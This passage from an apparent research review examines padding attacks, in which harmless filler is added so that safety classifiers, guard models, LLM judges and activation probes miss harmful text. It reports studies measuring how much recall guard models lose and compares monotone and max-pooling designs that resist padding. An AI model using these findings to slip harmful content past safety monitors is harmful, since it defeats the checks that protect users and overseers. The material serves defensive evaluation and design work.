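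The gains vary on ordinary retrieval tests. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), logarithmic scaling raised a model's accuracy in finding one item among several similar ones from 92 to 98 per cent at 16,000 tokens. On a task that required following a chain of variables, accuracy rose only from 17 to 19 per cent.

Sparse attention gives tokens with low logits a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) proved in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that adding a token with a low enough logit can leave all the existing weights unchanged. With softmax, every added token takes some weight from the existing ones. In the earlier attention example, where the offending word had a logit of 5 and the others had 0, 146 neutral words were enough to clear the text. Under sparsemax, one of the sparse schemes, the offending word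 would keep all the attention however many of those words the attacker added.

The same proof covers the opposite case, in which an added token with a high enough logit takes all the attention. A single filler word with a logit of 6 would leave the offending word about 27 per cent of the attention under softmax and none under sparsemax. Sparse attention therefore protects well against large amounts of low-logit filler but can fail completely against a single high-logit word. Vasylenko and colleagues report 95.3 per cent accuracy on a recall task with 65,000 tokens after training on only 64, but nobody had chosen the irrelevant tokens in that task to attract attention.

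Repeated filler is a separate problem, because each copy takes another share of softmax attention even if no single copy has a high logit. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, analysed two ways to deal with it when something outside the model has already grouped similar passages. Count correction divides each passage's weight by the size of its group. This fully cancels the extra weight from exact copies, but a passage in a varied group may match the query unusually well and still take a large share. Averaging the scores within each group before computing the weights removes that advantage too.

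Park tried both on 924 banking questions, measuring how much attention went to stored sentences with the same meaning as the question. The table shows three of the conditions. In each, only one stored sentence was relevant, and some irrelevant meanings had eight sentences each.

| Irrelevant sentences | Ordinary attention | Count correction | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight exact copies | 0.288 | 0.379 | 0.379 |
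| Eight different sentences with one meaning | 0.234 | 0.342 | 0.440 |
| As above, with three of them in the relevant sentence's group | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.005 |

Without any repetition, all three methods gave 0.379, so both corrections completely undid the effect of exact copies. With varied sentences, averaging did better. But averaging nearly erased the relevant sentence's effect when three irrelevant sentences were in the same group. Park took the groups from the dataset's labels, which nobody was trying to manipulate. A detector that grouped sentences by paragraph would let the attacker choose which filler to group with the threat.

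## Do language models miss harmful text when it is padded?

The proofs about transformers allow long padding to change a verdict, but they don't show how often it does. Researchers measured this several times in 2025 and 2026, with very different results. In one test, thirteen safety classifiers caught about three quarters of harmful texts without long padding and about a quarter with it. In another, padding reversed at most one flag in twenty.

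The studies also tested different kinds of models. Fine-tuned encoders, such as BERT, are fairly small networks trained on labelled texts to output a class. Instruction-tuned models answer a written request in words. Most of those in these studies are also small by current standards, with 4 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems, and a developer can use one as a judge by writing the rules into its prompt.

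### Encoders and distracting words

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested existing toxicity detectors on English comments altered in nine ways, one of which was to put distracting words around the text. They used about 1,300 comments for each alteration. The paper doesn't directly report accuracy on the original comments, so the first column here is worked back from each detector's average drop in accuracy across the nine alterations.

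| Detector | Accuracy, original comments | Accuracy, distracting words added |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 87% | 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84% | 81% |
| ToxicBERT | 72% | 75% |
| ToxicRoBERTa | 83% | 80% |
| Detoxify, original | 89% | 76% |
| Detoxify, multilingual | 87% | 82% |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 86% | 80% |
| ParaDetox | 87% | 73% |
| DeTox | 82% | 67% |
| ContiGuard, trained on altered text | 89% | 90% |

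The first two are commercial services and the rest are fine-tuned encoders. The losses vary a lot, and ToxicBERT gained a little. Perspective lost the most, although it had held up fairly well against added common words in 2018.

Accuracy doesn't show whether a detector missed toxic comments or flagged harmless ones. Some detectors scored almost exactly 50 per cent on other alterations, which suggests that about half of the comments were toxic. If so, and if all of the original Detoxify's new errors were misses, its recall fell by about 27 points.

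ContiGuard is a BERT classifier that Kang and colleagues trained on the nine alterations one after another. It also receives notes from a large language model on what each text probably means. Without the notes, its average accuracy across the nine alterations fell from 86 to 82 per cent. But BERT trained on all nine at once also averaged 86 per cent, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on altered text. As in the 2018 retraining experiments, the same procedure produced both the training and the test texts. Detectors trained on a single alteration did badly on most of the others.

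Where the added words go also matters. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports that harmless words inserted into spam had less effect on fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 filters the later they came in the email, so appending them was the weakest version of the attack.

### Picking out the harmful sentences

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested three instruction-tuned models without further training: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They used three datasets of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. For each prompt, they mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random, numbered them, and asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful ones.

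The prompts were 600, 1,500, 3,000 or 6,000 tokens long, and harmful sentences made up 5, 10, 25 or 50 per cent of each prompt. Each setting had 128 trials, each with a new random mixture. Qwen and Mistral, which accept longer inputs, also got prompts of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, with similar results.

The researchers also asked about each sentence separately. Llama then found 89 per cent of the hate speech, 89 per cent of the offensive sentences and 98 per cent of the toxic ones. But in the first two datasets it flagged about 70 per cent of all sentences. The published figures imply that it flagged about 60 per cent of the harmless sentences in the hate speech dataset.

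In the long prompts, Llama's recall was below this baseline on all three datasets. To isolate dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser fixed the number of harmful sentences at between 10 and 100 and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall and precision fell in all three models as the number of harmless sentences grew. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate the values, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

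Models flagged about as many sentences as were actually harmful, even when they flagged the wrong ones. This makes the fall in recall harder to interpret. As harmful sentences become rarer, a model that flags about the right number has to apply a stricter threshold, so it will miss a larger share of them even if it is just as good at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones.

Suppose a model's scores for harmful and harmless sentences form two bell curves whose centres are 1.5 standard deviations apart, and it flags as many sentences as there are harmful ones. When half the sentences are harmful, it finds 77 per cent of them. When 5 per cent are harmful, it finds about 37 per cent, although the curves haven't moved. Some of the measured dilution may therefore come from a stricter cut-off, not from harmful sentences becoming harder to tell from the others. Either way, the verdict on each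 sentence depended on how much of the whole prompt was harmful, which is a kind of judging by prevalence.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser say that the models did best when about a quarter of the prompt was harmful. They are referring to macro-averaged F1, which also counts performance on harmless sentences. Recall and precision for harmful sentences were still rising when 50 per cent of the prompt was harmful.

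Listing every harmful sentence is also harder than flagging a text that contains one. A 6,000-token prompt that is 5 per cent harmful has about ten harmful sentences, and a moderation system needs to detect only one to flag the text. A model that found each with a probability of 0.3 would find at least one 97 per cent of the time if the detections were independent. They probably aren't, but a model could still be useful for flagging harmful texts even if it did poorly at listing every harmful sentence.

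To test position, the researchers used 1,500-token prompts that were a quarter harmful and put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third. The models generally found the most harmful sentences in the first third and the fewest in the last, though Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the datasets. Padding the end of a message therefore leaves the harmful text at the start, where these models were usually best at finding it.

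The models also found explicit harm more easily than implicit harm, which is hostile in meaning but contains no slur or other obviously harmful word. The same was true when they judged one sentence at a time. The table shows the percentage of harmful sentences they found in that setting, where half of the sentences were harmful.

| Dataset | Llama, explicit | Llama, implicit | Qwen, explicit | Qwen, implicit | Mistral, explicit | Mistral, implicit |
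|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 96 | 88 | 89 | 69 | 98 | 89 |
| Offensive language | 94 | 81 | 87 | 59 | 90 | 72 |
| Toxicity | 99 | 97 | 98 | 88 | 99 | 95 |

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested implicit and explicit harm at only one prompt length and one share of harmful text, so their experiment doesn't show whether padding hides implicit harm more.

### Guard models in long texts

A guard model is a language model that checks whether messages to or from a chatbot are safe. It classifies the text as a whole, which is closer to the task in the 2018 experiments.

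She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, studied chatbots that look up documents and add them to the user's question. They gave five models 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, which the team prompted to act as guards.

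The passages changed 11 per cent of the verdicts on average, with a range of 3 to 24 per cent across models. On average, 72 per cent of the changes were for the worse, and the rest were corrections. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, and about nine in ten of its changes were for the worse.

Dilution doesn't explain these results well. Adding a single passage produced most of the effect, and adding up to ten made little further difference for most of the models. Dilution should also make a model miss more harmful questions, but the added text sometimes led models to catch ones they had missed before. She et al. concluded that neither the length of the added text nor its relevance was the main cause.

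Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) used far more filler in *LongGuard*. They embedded individual harmful and harmless texts from 17 public benchmarks in Wikipedia passages, for a total length of 256 to 32,768 words each. The table shows the percentage of harmful texts caught by some of the thirteen guard models they tested. Qwen3Guard has a middle class, "controversial", which its strict setting treats as harmful and its loose setting as harmless.

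| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, 20 billion parameters | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion, strict | 88 | 85 | 80 | 63 | 33 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion, loose | 57 | 44 | 39 | 31 | 10 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 56 | 25 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
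| Average of all thirteen, strict settings | 76 | 64 | 45 | 33 | 25 |

The average verdict on harmless texts hardly changed, so the models weren't simply answering at random. But some stopped working properly. At the greatest length, 40 per cent of WildGuard's answers weren't in the required format, and Chen and colleagues counted those as wrong.

A control experiment helps separate the effect of dilution from that of length. When Chen and colleagues padded harmful text with copies of itself, average recall fell from 85 to 68 per cent, a loss of 18 points. When they used Wikipedia passages instead, it fell by 51 points. They concluded that dilution was the main cause and that length had a smaller effect.

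The control can't show whether the filler was neutral. To avoid adding harmful material by accident, Chen and colleagues removed every Wikipedia passage that any of a set of guard models flagged, which left only text that those models had already labelled safe. The filler may therefore have worked partly as evidence of harmlessness, as good words do in spam.

The type of filler also affected recall. In a smaller test on six of the models, lengthening the text from 256 to 32,768 words lowered recall by 41 points when the filler was real chatbot conversations, 35 when it was computer code and 33 when it was Chinese Wikipedia. Guard models caught more harmful passages at the very start or end of a user's message than in the middle, and the gap reached 31 points at 16,384 words.

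Chen and colleagues also measured attention to the harmful passage in the same six models. It fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level as the text became 128 times longer, so it dispersed much more slowly than the text grew. In another test, on texts of 8,192 words or more, they let the models attend only to the harmful passage, and recall rose from 48 to 70 per cent. When the models could attend only to an equal amount of filler, they still flagged 24 per cent of the texts, so some of their correct verdicts on long texts probably had nothing to do with the harmful passage.

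### Frontier models as judges

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that padding had almost no effect on whether harmful requests were flagged. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, three open-weight GLM models, and Jev, a specialized commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text. They added 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text before, after or around each harmful request. With padding, the systems missed between 0 and 5 per cent of the requests they had flagged without it.

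Even an effect of up to 5 per cent may be an overestimate, because it is hard to distinguish from the models' ordinary inconsistency. When Li and colleagues sent the five language models the same unpadded requests again, between 5 and 9 per cent of the decisions changed. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the changes on repeated requests went in both directions and included small ones, such as from "block" to "review".

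Li and colleagues call the result inconclusive because it provides little evidence about borderline requests. They had planned to compare requests near Jev's threshold with requests far from it. Only 5 of the 79 requests that Jev blocked in their main dataset were close to the threshold, so they used short, blunt questions from another dataset as the borderline group. Those questions were even further from the threshold than the first group. Both groups therefore consisted mostly of clear cases, where a score can fall a long way without changing the verdict.

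The filler also made the test easy, since it was one harmless paragraph repeated to reach the right length. Kurita and colleagues used repeated text too when they found that padding had only a small effect on BERT.

### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains part of the difference. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 5 points between 256 and 16,384 words in the same test where WildGuard fell almost to zero. That is close to what Li and colleagues found for larger systems. The test texts were also somewhat longer than theirs, since an English word usually takes more than one token.

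Size alone doesn't predict how well a model detects padded harmful text. PolyGuard, with 7 billion parameters, did far better than Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion. Writing out reasoning before the verdict isn't enough either. Two guard models that do this, GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning, lost 44 and 63 points in Chen and colleagues' test. In a study by She and colleagues, setting the gpt-oss models to reason for longer brought only marginal improvements. Chen and colleagues point out that developers train and test guard models almost entirely on short texts. Frontier models get much more training on long documents, which may be why they do better, but none of these studies tested this.

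The choice of filler probably matters as much for language models as it did for spam filters. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) found that adding random harmless emails didn't reduce the recall of a detector that sums word weights, but repeating words with strongly negative weights did. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and Akhil P (2026) found that a small encoder model was more vulnerable to added text that named a particular label than to neutral filler. The frontier-model test didn't use padding chosen for its effect on the judge.

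A text's distance from the threshold may also explain a good deal, and Qwen3Guard's two settings give some evidence for this. They use the same model and were tested on the same padded texts, but have different thresholds. Between 256 and 4,096 words, the strict setting lost 9 per cent of the harmful texts it had been catching and the loose setting lost 30 per cent, presumably because more of the texts it caught had scored only just above its threshold. Li and colleagues' test had very few such texts, so its low figures may be due as much to the clarity of the requests as to the strength of the models.

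## Which designs keep a detection when text is added?

Retraining on padded texts is the easiest defence to add, because it changes a classifier's weights but not its design. It worked well in the hate speech and spam experiments, but the defenders knew which words the attacker would use, and the method includes no protection against words they hadn't seen. Other designs restrict how any added word can change the score, but they are usually somewhat less accurate on unpadded texts.

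### Retraining against new filler

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, measured how much padding a spam filter needs in its training data. They added 500 good words to half of the spam in their test set, which reduced the recall of a logistic regression filter from 0.99 to 0.57. Adding just 10 good words to half of the training spam raised recall by 32 per cent, to about 0.75. When they added 30 or more to the training spam, good words in a test message began to make the filter more likely to label it as spam. The words added to the training and test spam came from the same list of 1,000, and the researchers warn that retraining works only if the spammer keeps using the same words.

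Herzog and colleagues retrained Android malware detectors against an attacker who added harmless code to every malicious app each month, choosing the code to suit the latest version of the detector. Each month, they then retrained the detector on the 400 apps with its least certain classifications, using correct labels. Over 30 months, the attack still hid all the malware that a linear detector called Drebin would otherwise have caught. For DRMD, a neural detector, including padded apps in the training data cut that share from 100 per cent to 26 per cent. Retraining can therefore help a lot even when the attacker adapts to every update, but it doesn't help reliably.

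### Looking for anomalies

Besides keyword lists, Gröndahl and colleagues proposed anomaly detection as a remedy in 2018. An anomaly detector learns what ordinary texts look like and flags texts that differ. This may seem to solve the problem, since the detector has no harmless class that filler could count as evidence for.

Anomaly detection protects against filler only when it checks each part of a text separately. Suppose a detector scores each word by how unusual it is, giving 9 to an offending word and 2 to an ordinary one, and flags a text if the average is at least 3. A text with one offending word and three ordinary ones averages 3.75. Adding four more ordinary words lowers the average to 2.875, and the detector no longer flags the text. If the detector instead flags any text with a part that scores above some limit, adding ordinary words makes no difference. A classifier that checked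 each part separately would have the same protection.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested a compression-based spam filter that comes fairly close to scoring a whole text by how unusual it is. The filter has one model of spam and one of legitimate mail, and it chooses the class whose model compresses the message better. When it received the same cleaned-up text as ordinary filters, added good words hurt it about as much as they hurt the others. It did much better on the raw emails, but it read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message, and the padding was at the end. When the researchers raised the limit to 5,000 bytes, recall with 500 added words was 0.70, and at 10,000 bytes it was 0.63. Much of the apparent resistance probably came from not reading the padding.

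### Judging an email by its parts

Multiple-instance learning builds the idea of presence into the training itself. Jorgensen and colleagues treated each email as a bag of parts and counted it as spam if at least one part was spam. A logistic regression gives each part a probability p of being spam, using the same weights for every part, and the filter combines them:

P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

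If one part has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the email's probability is 0.91. Lowering the second part to 0 reduces the email's probability only to 0.90, because the result is never below the highest probability among the parts. During training, the algorithm receives labels only for whole emails and adjusts the weights until the combined probabilities fit those labels.

This helps only if the good words end up in a different part from the spam. The researchers tried four ways of dividing an email:

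- Split-half cuts it in the middle.
- Split-term sorts its words into three groups, according to whether they were more common in spam, more common in legitimate mail or neither.
- Split-projection makes two versions of the email's list of word values, one projected onto a typical spam message and the other onto a typical legitimate one.
- Split-subtraction also makes two versions, by subtracting the average spam message from the email's word values and then, separately, the average legitimate one.

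The researchers used 36,674 emails from a public collection, sorted by date, and tested each filter on later mail than it had trained on. The good words were the 1,000 with the highest ratio of frequency in legitimate mail to frequency in spam. Only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 that the filters used, so when 500 words were added, roughly 50 could affect a filter. The table gives recall with each filter's precision held at 0.9. Since the researchers padded only half of the spam, the last column estimates recall on that half, assuming each filter still caught the other half as well as before.

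| Filter | No words added | 500 words added to half the spam | Estimate for the padded half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 0.963 | 0.927 | 0.89 |
| Split-half | 0.972 | 0.673 | 0.37 |
| Split-projection | 0.938 | 0.607 | 0.28 |
| Logistic regression, no splitting | 0.986 | 0.567 | 0.15 |
| Split-subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 | 0.08 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 | 0.02 |

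Split-term was by far the best at keeping detections when text was added, though it lost about two points of recall on unpadded mail. Split-subtraction was no better than not splitting. Subtracting a fixed average from a message changes its weighted sum by a constant, so good words lower the score by the same amount with or without the subtraction.

Split-half has a different weakness. The filter still adds up evidence in both directions within each half, so good words can outweigh spam in the same half. If a spammer appends 50 good words to a 100-word message, the cut falls after 75 words and the first half is all spam. With 500 good words, the cut falls after 300, and the first half has twice as many good words as original ones. Recall held up fairly well until the researchers had added more than 50 words. Scattering the good words through the message, instead of putting them at the end,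 reduced recall further, from 0.673 to 0.506.

Split-term ignores position, so scattering the added words doesn't help against it. In a harder test, Jorgensen and colleagues assumed a spammer who knew the training data and added every good word the filter used to every spam message. Recall fell to 0.743 for split-term and to below 0.06 for the three filters that don't split emails. They considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

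The figure of 0.743 is close to a result from another of their experiments, in which they discarded the neutral and legitimate groups and kept only the spam words. Adding good words then had no effect, but recall never exceeded 0.757. Presumably the full attack made the other two groups useless for detection, so split-term caught about as much spam as it could with the spam words alone.

### Weights that can't be negative

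Discarding evidence that a message is harmless gives complete protection, and it can be done more simply than by splitting emails. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers whose weights can't fall below zero, by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. A word that points to legitimate mail ends up with a weight of zero and no longer affects the verdict.

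The score is then a sum of non-negative weights plus a negative constant b, so the classifier flags a text when the weights of its words add up to at least the size of b. An empty text is classified as harmless by default. Harmless training examples determine how large b has to be. This is close to the keyword lists that Gröndahl and colleagues wanted to bring back, except that training chooses the keywords, weights them and sets the total needed for a flag. The same method works for neural networks if the weights and outputs of every layer after the input are non-negative.

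Fleshman and colleagues compared ordinary and non-negative logistic regression on two public spam collections. The attacker knew the weights and added the most negatively weighted words.

| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Good words needed to clear all spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 mail, ordinary | 96.5% | 0.974 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 7 |
| 2006 mail, non-negative | 82.6% | 0.912 | 0.820 | 0.864 | impossible |
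| 2007 mail, ordinary | 99.7% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 4 |
| 2007 mail, non-negative | 93.6% | 0.962 | 0.940 | 0.951 | impossible |

Adding text can never undo a detection by the non-negative filters, but on unpadded mail the 2006 filter lost nearly 14 points of accuracy. If the test mail contained the same proportion of spam as the whole collection, these filters also blocked about 15 per cent of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7 per cent in 2007, and few mail providers could accept either rate.

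The researchers argue that their result beats multiple-instance learning, since the non-negative filter's 0.912 precision and 0.820 recall are better than split-term's 0.772 and 0.743 under the full attack. This advantage holds only against a spammer who knows everything about the filter. Without an attack, split-term had a recall of 0.963 at a precision of 0.9, and it still did better than the non-negative filter with 500 good words added to half of the spam. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different numbers of words and divided the mail differently.

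Non-negative weights reduce accuracy less on Windows malware. An ordinary logistic regression on short byte sequences had an accuracy of 95.5 per cent, but an attacker could get every malicious file past it by adding the 41 most harmless-looking sequences. The non-negative version had an accuracy of 91.1 per cent, and the attack did not make it miss any more files. Its lower accuracy was almost entirely due to lower recall. Fleshman and colleagues regard that as acceptable, because antivirus companies would rather miss some malware than block legitimate programs.

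They found that adding bytes to files removed 95.4 per cent of the detections made by MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The non-negative version was supposed to guarantee no losses, but it lost 0.6 per cent. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special end-of-file value. Malicious files in the training data tended to be shorter, so the network had learned to treat that value as weak evidence of malware. Added bytes replaced some of these values, which removed evidence from the network's input even though nothing was removed from the file. The designer can easily prevent this by setting the special value to zero.

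### How much accuracy does monotonicity cost?

Non-negative weights are one way to build a monotone classifier. Estimates of how much accuracy this loses vary widely. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, applied the restriction to a neural network for Android malware. The network missed 6.29 per cent of the malware and flagged 0.75 per cent of the harmless apps, which he considered no significant loss. He also tried to recover accuracy by penalizing negative weights instead of forbidding them, but even the best of these versions did worse on every measure than the strict one.

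In the same year, Incer and colleagues trained monotone decision trees on Windows programs. Herzog and colleagues report that this reduced the detection rate by about 13 per cent, which Incer's team regarded as the trade-off for security.

The newer tests by Herzog and colleagues gave much worse results. They rebuilt the type of network that Kouzemtchenko had used, and making it non-negative reduced its F1 from 37.5 to 13.1 (on a scale of 0 to 100). One likely reason is that they trained on apps from 2021 and tested on apps from mid-2022 to the end of 2024, whereas Kouzemtchenko mentions no separation by date. Malware changes over time, and a monotone detector is of little use against malware whose suspicious features are new. The newer detectors also used only 10,000 features, compared with more than half a million in the older study. But raising the number to 100,000 increased the non-negative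 network's F1 only to 16.7, so the smaller number of features can't be the main explanation.

A monotone detector also has a limit that training can't remove. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, it must score at least as high, so the detector can't flag the malware without a false alarm. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32 per cent of the malware when detectors used 10,000 features, 14 per cent with 100,000, and only 3 per cent when a detector used every feature in an app, including ones that never occurred in training. Much of the missed malware may therefore result from how few of each app's features the detector uses.

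### MalSets, step by step

Herzog and colleagues designed the detector MalSets to keep the guarantee with smaller drawbacks. It starts with the set of text strings that a program extracts from an app, such as the names of the app's permissions and the functions it calls. A typical app has about 200 of these strings.

First, a general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers. A small neural network then reduces each list to 200 non-negative numbers, called channels. This network can use negative weights, so it can learn that one detail of a string makes another less suspicious, but it processes each string alone. Next, the detector takes the highest value in each channel across all the strings. The last step, which the researchers call the head, multiplies these 200 maxima by non-negative weights and adds a constant.

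In an invented example, an app contains two strings, each with a value in two channels. The permission to send text messages has values of 2.0 and 0.1, and the permission to use the internet has 0.2 and 0.3. The channel maxima are therefore 2.0 and 0.3. With weights of 1 and 0.5, and leaving out the constant, the score is 2.15. If an attacker adds a string with values of 0 and 0, both maxima stay the same, and so does the score. If the added string instead has values of 0.1 and 0.8, the second maximum rises to 0.8 and the score to 2.4.

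In general, if S is the original set, o the added strings and r the list of maxima, then in every channel

r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S)

The head's weights are never negative, so a rise in a channel can't lower the score. An attacker therefore can't lower the score by adding strings, no matter how many they add or how much they know about the detector.

Maximum pooling needs the restricted head, since the strongest attack nearly always succeeded without it. Restricting only the last layer of an ordinary network doesn't work, because harmless features can cancel suspicious ones before that layer, and the same attack still hid every detection. When the researchers added up the channel values instead of using maximum pooling, the detector was just as safe, because none of those values is negative, but its F1 was about two points lower.

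The tests covered 224,965 apps from Google's store, about a tenth of them malware. Attackers could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. The third column of the table gives the share of detections that the strongest of five attacks removed, and the last gives the F1 score when the monthly retraining also included the attacked malware.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Detections lost to the strongest attack | F1, retrained under attack |
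|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Linear, non-negative | 23.6 | 0% | 23.6 |
| Decision trees (LightGBM) | 38.1 | 100% | 9.1 |
| Decision trees, monotone | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 100% | 17.4 |
| Neural network, non-negative | 13.1 | 0% | 13.1 |
| Neural network (DRMD) | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 |
| MalSets with an unrestricted head | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 |
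| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

An attacker who knew nothing about the features a detector used could still remove, on average, 62 per cent of the detections made by detectors that weren't monotone, by adding random pieces of code.

MalSets did much better than the other monotone detectors and beat ten of the twelve existing detectors even without an attack. Its F1 was still a fifth lower than that of the same design with an unrestricted head. An F1 of 38 is also low. If precision and recall were equal, MalSets would miss about six in ten malicious apps. The guarantee that padding never loses a detection helps only with malware that the detector catches before padding.

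The value of the restriction depends on how common padding is. When every malicious app was padded and the detectors were retrained each month, the version with an unrestricted head scored 36.7, slightly below MalSets but within the variation between training runs. Against a more persistent attacker, who kept adding code until the app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling, its score fell to 30.3. If only a small share of malware were padded, the unrestricted version would probably catch more overall.

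### From sets of features to running text

The proof for MalSets assumes that each string has the same channel values whatever else is in the app. That assumption suits lists of permissions, but the words in a text affect each other's meaning. For example, adding "at chess" to "I will kill you" makes it no longer a threat. An encoder such as BERT uses the surrounding words to represent each word, so adding "at chess" also changes the numbers for "kill". The highest value in a channel can then fall, and a monotone head lowers the score when it does.

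Encoding each word alone would restore the guarantee that added text can't lower the score, but "kill" would then count the same in a threat and in a chess report. A compromise would encode every run of up to about ten consecutive words separately and take the maximum score over the runs. Text added before or after the original leaves the original runs intact, so the score can't fall. But "I will kill you" would still be a run in the sentence about chess, so the detector would flag both that sentence and the threat, or neither. Words inserted in the middle could also break up a run that triggers the detection.

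Splitting a text into sentences needs similar care, because an attacker can add words to the last sentence instead of starting a new one. Herzog and colleagues make the same objection to the spam filters of 2008, in which words added to one part of an email could still lower that part's score.

Appended words don't change how GPT-style models encode earlier words. A detector built on such a model that takes the highest score over all positions can therefore use the preceding words as context and still keep a detection when text is appended, though text placed in front can make it lose one.

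### Probes inside Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested detectors of roughly this kind on its Gemini models. The detectors were probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token as it processes a prompt. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes very little extra computation. Google DeepMind used these probes to look for requests for help with cyberattacks.

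The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones. They made the long prompts by adding whole codebases to real coding requests or to requests for help with an attack. The harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe scores each token and takes the mean. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token request makes up one part in 9,000, so it barely affects the mean. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. The MultiMax probe has several heads that each score every token, and it adds up the highest score from each head. The rolling probe computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest of these averages.

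The table shows how often each detector missed harmful requests or flagged harmless ones. The last two rows are general-purpose Gemini models that the researchers prompted to act as judges.

| Detector | Missed, short prompts | Missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
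| Maximum per head (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum over rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Mean pooling failed almost completely, as expected from the arithmetic. Taking the maximum per head fixed the misses but produced many more false alarms, because a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly. Averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum reduces the influence of any one stray token, and it kept both kinds of error low. Kramár and colleagues chose this design, the rolling probe, for their further experiments. They say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini, but they don't say which design those probes use.

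Some of these differences come from the thresholds. The researchers set each one on short prompts, but a mean tends to fall as harmless text is added and a maximum tends to rise. A threshold chosen for long prompts would have reduced MultiMax's false alarms but caused more misses on short ones.

If Gemini's activations for each token depend only on earlier text, as in GPT-style models, appended text can't lower the score of the MultiMax or rolling probe. The researchers don't make this argument, and it doesn't cover the prompts in which the code came first, where the low miss rates are a test result without a proof. An automated search for better probes independently arrived at taking the maximum per head, but it also gave each head a learned weight. If any of those weights is negative, added text can lower the score.

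Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as changing the design, but made training 22 times as expensive. Using the rolling probe to classify the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

None of these designs solves the problem of attackers who adapt to the detector. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and they cite an argument that such a reduction may be impossible. When another model rewrote the harmful requests as part of a story, the rolling probe missed 42 per cent of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent. Rewriting replaces the original words, so even a perfect guarantee against added text would not cover it.

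## What goes wrong when a classifier judges by presence alone?

If a classifier flags a text whenever any one part looks harmful, adding text can't undo a detection. But each added part is another chance of a false alarm, so long harmless texts are wrongly flagged most often. Such a classifier also ignores words that change what a passage means, such as a reporter's condemnation of the slur she is quoting.

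### How false alarms grow with length

Suppose a classifier splits a text into n parts and wrongly flags each harmless part with probability p, independently of the others. A harmless text passes only if every part passes, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The classifier therefore flags it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

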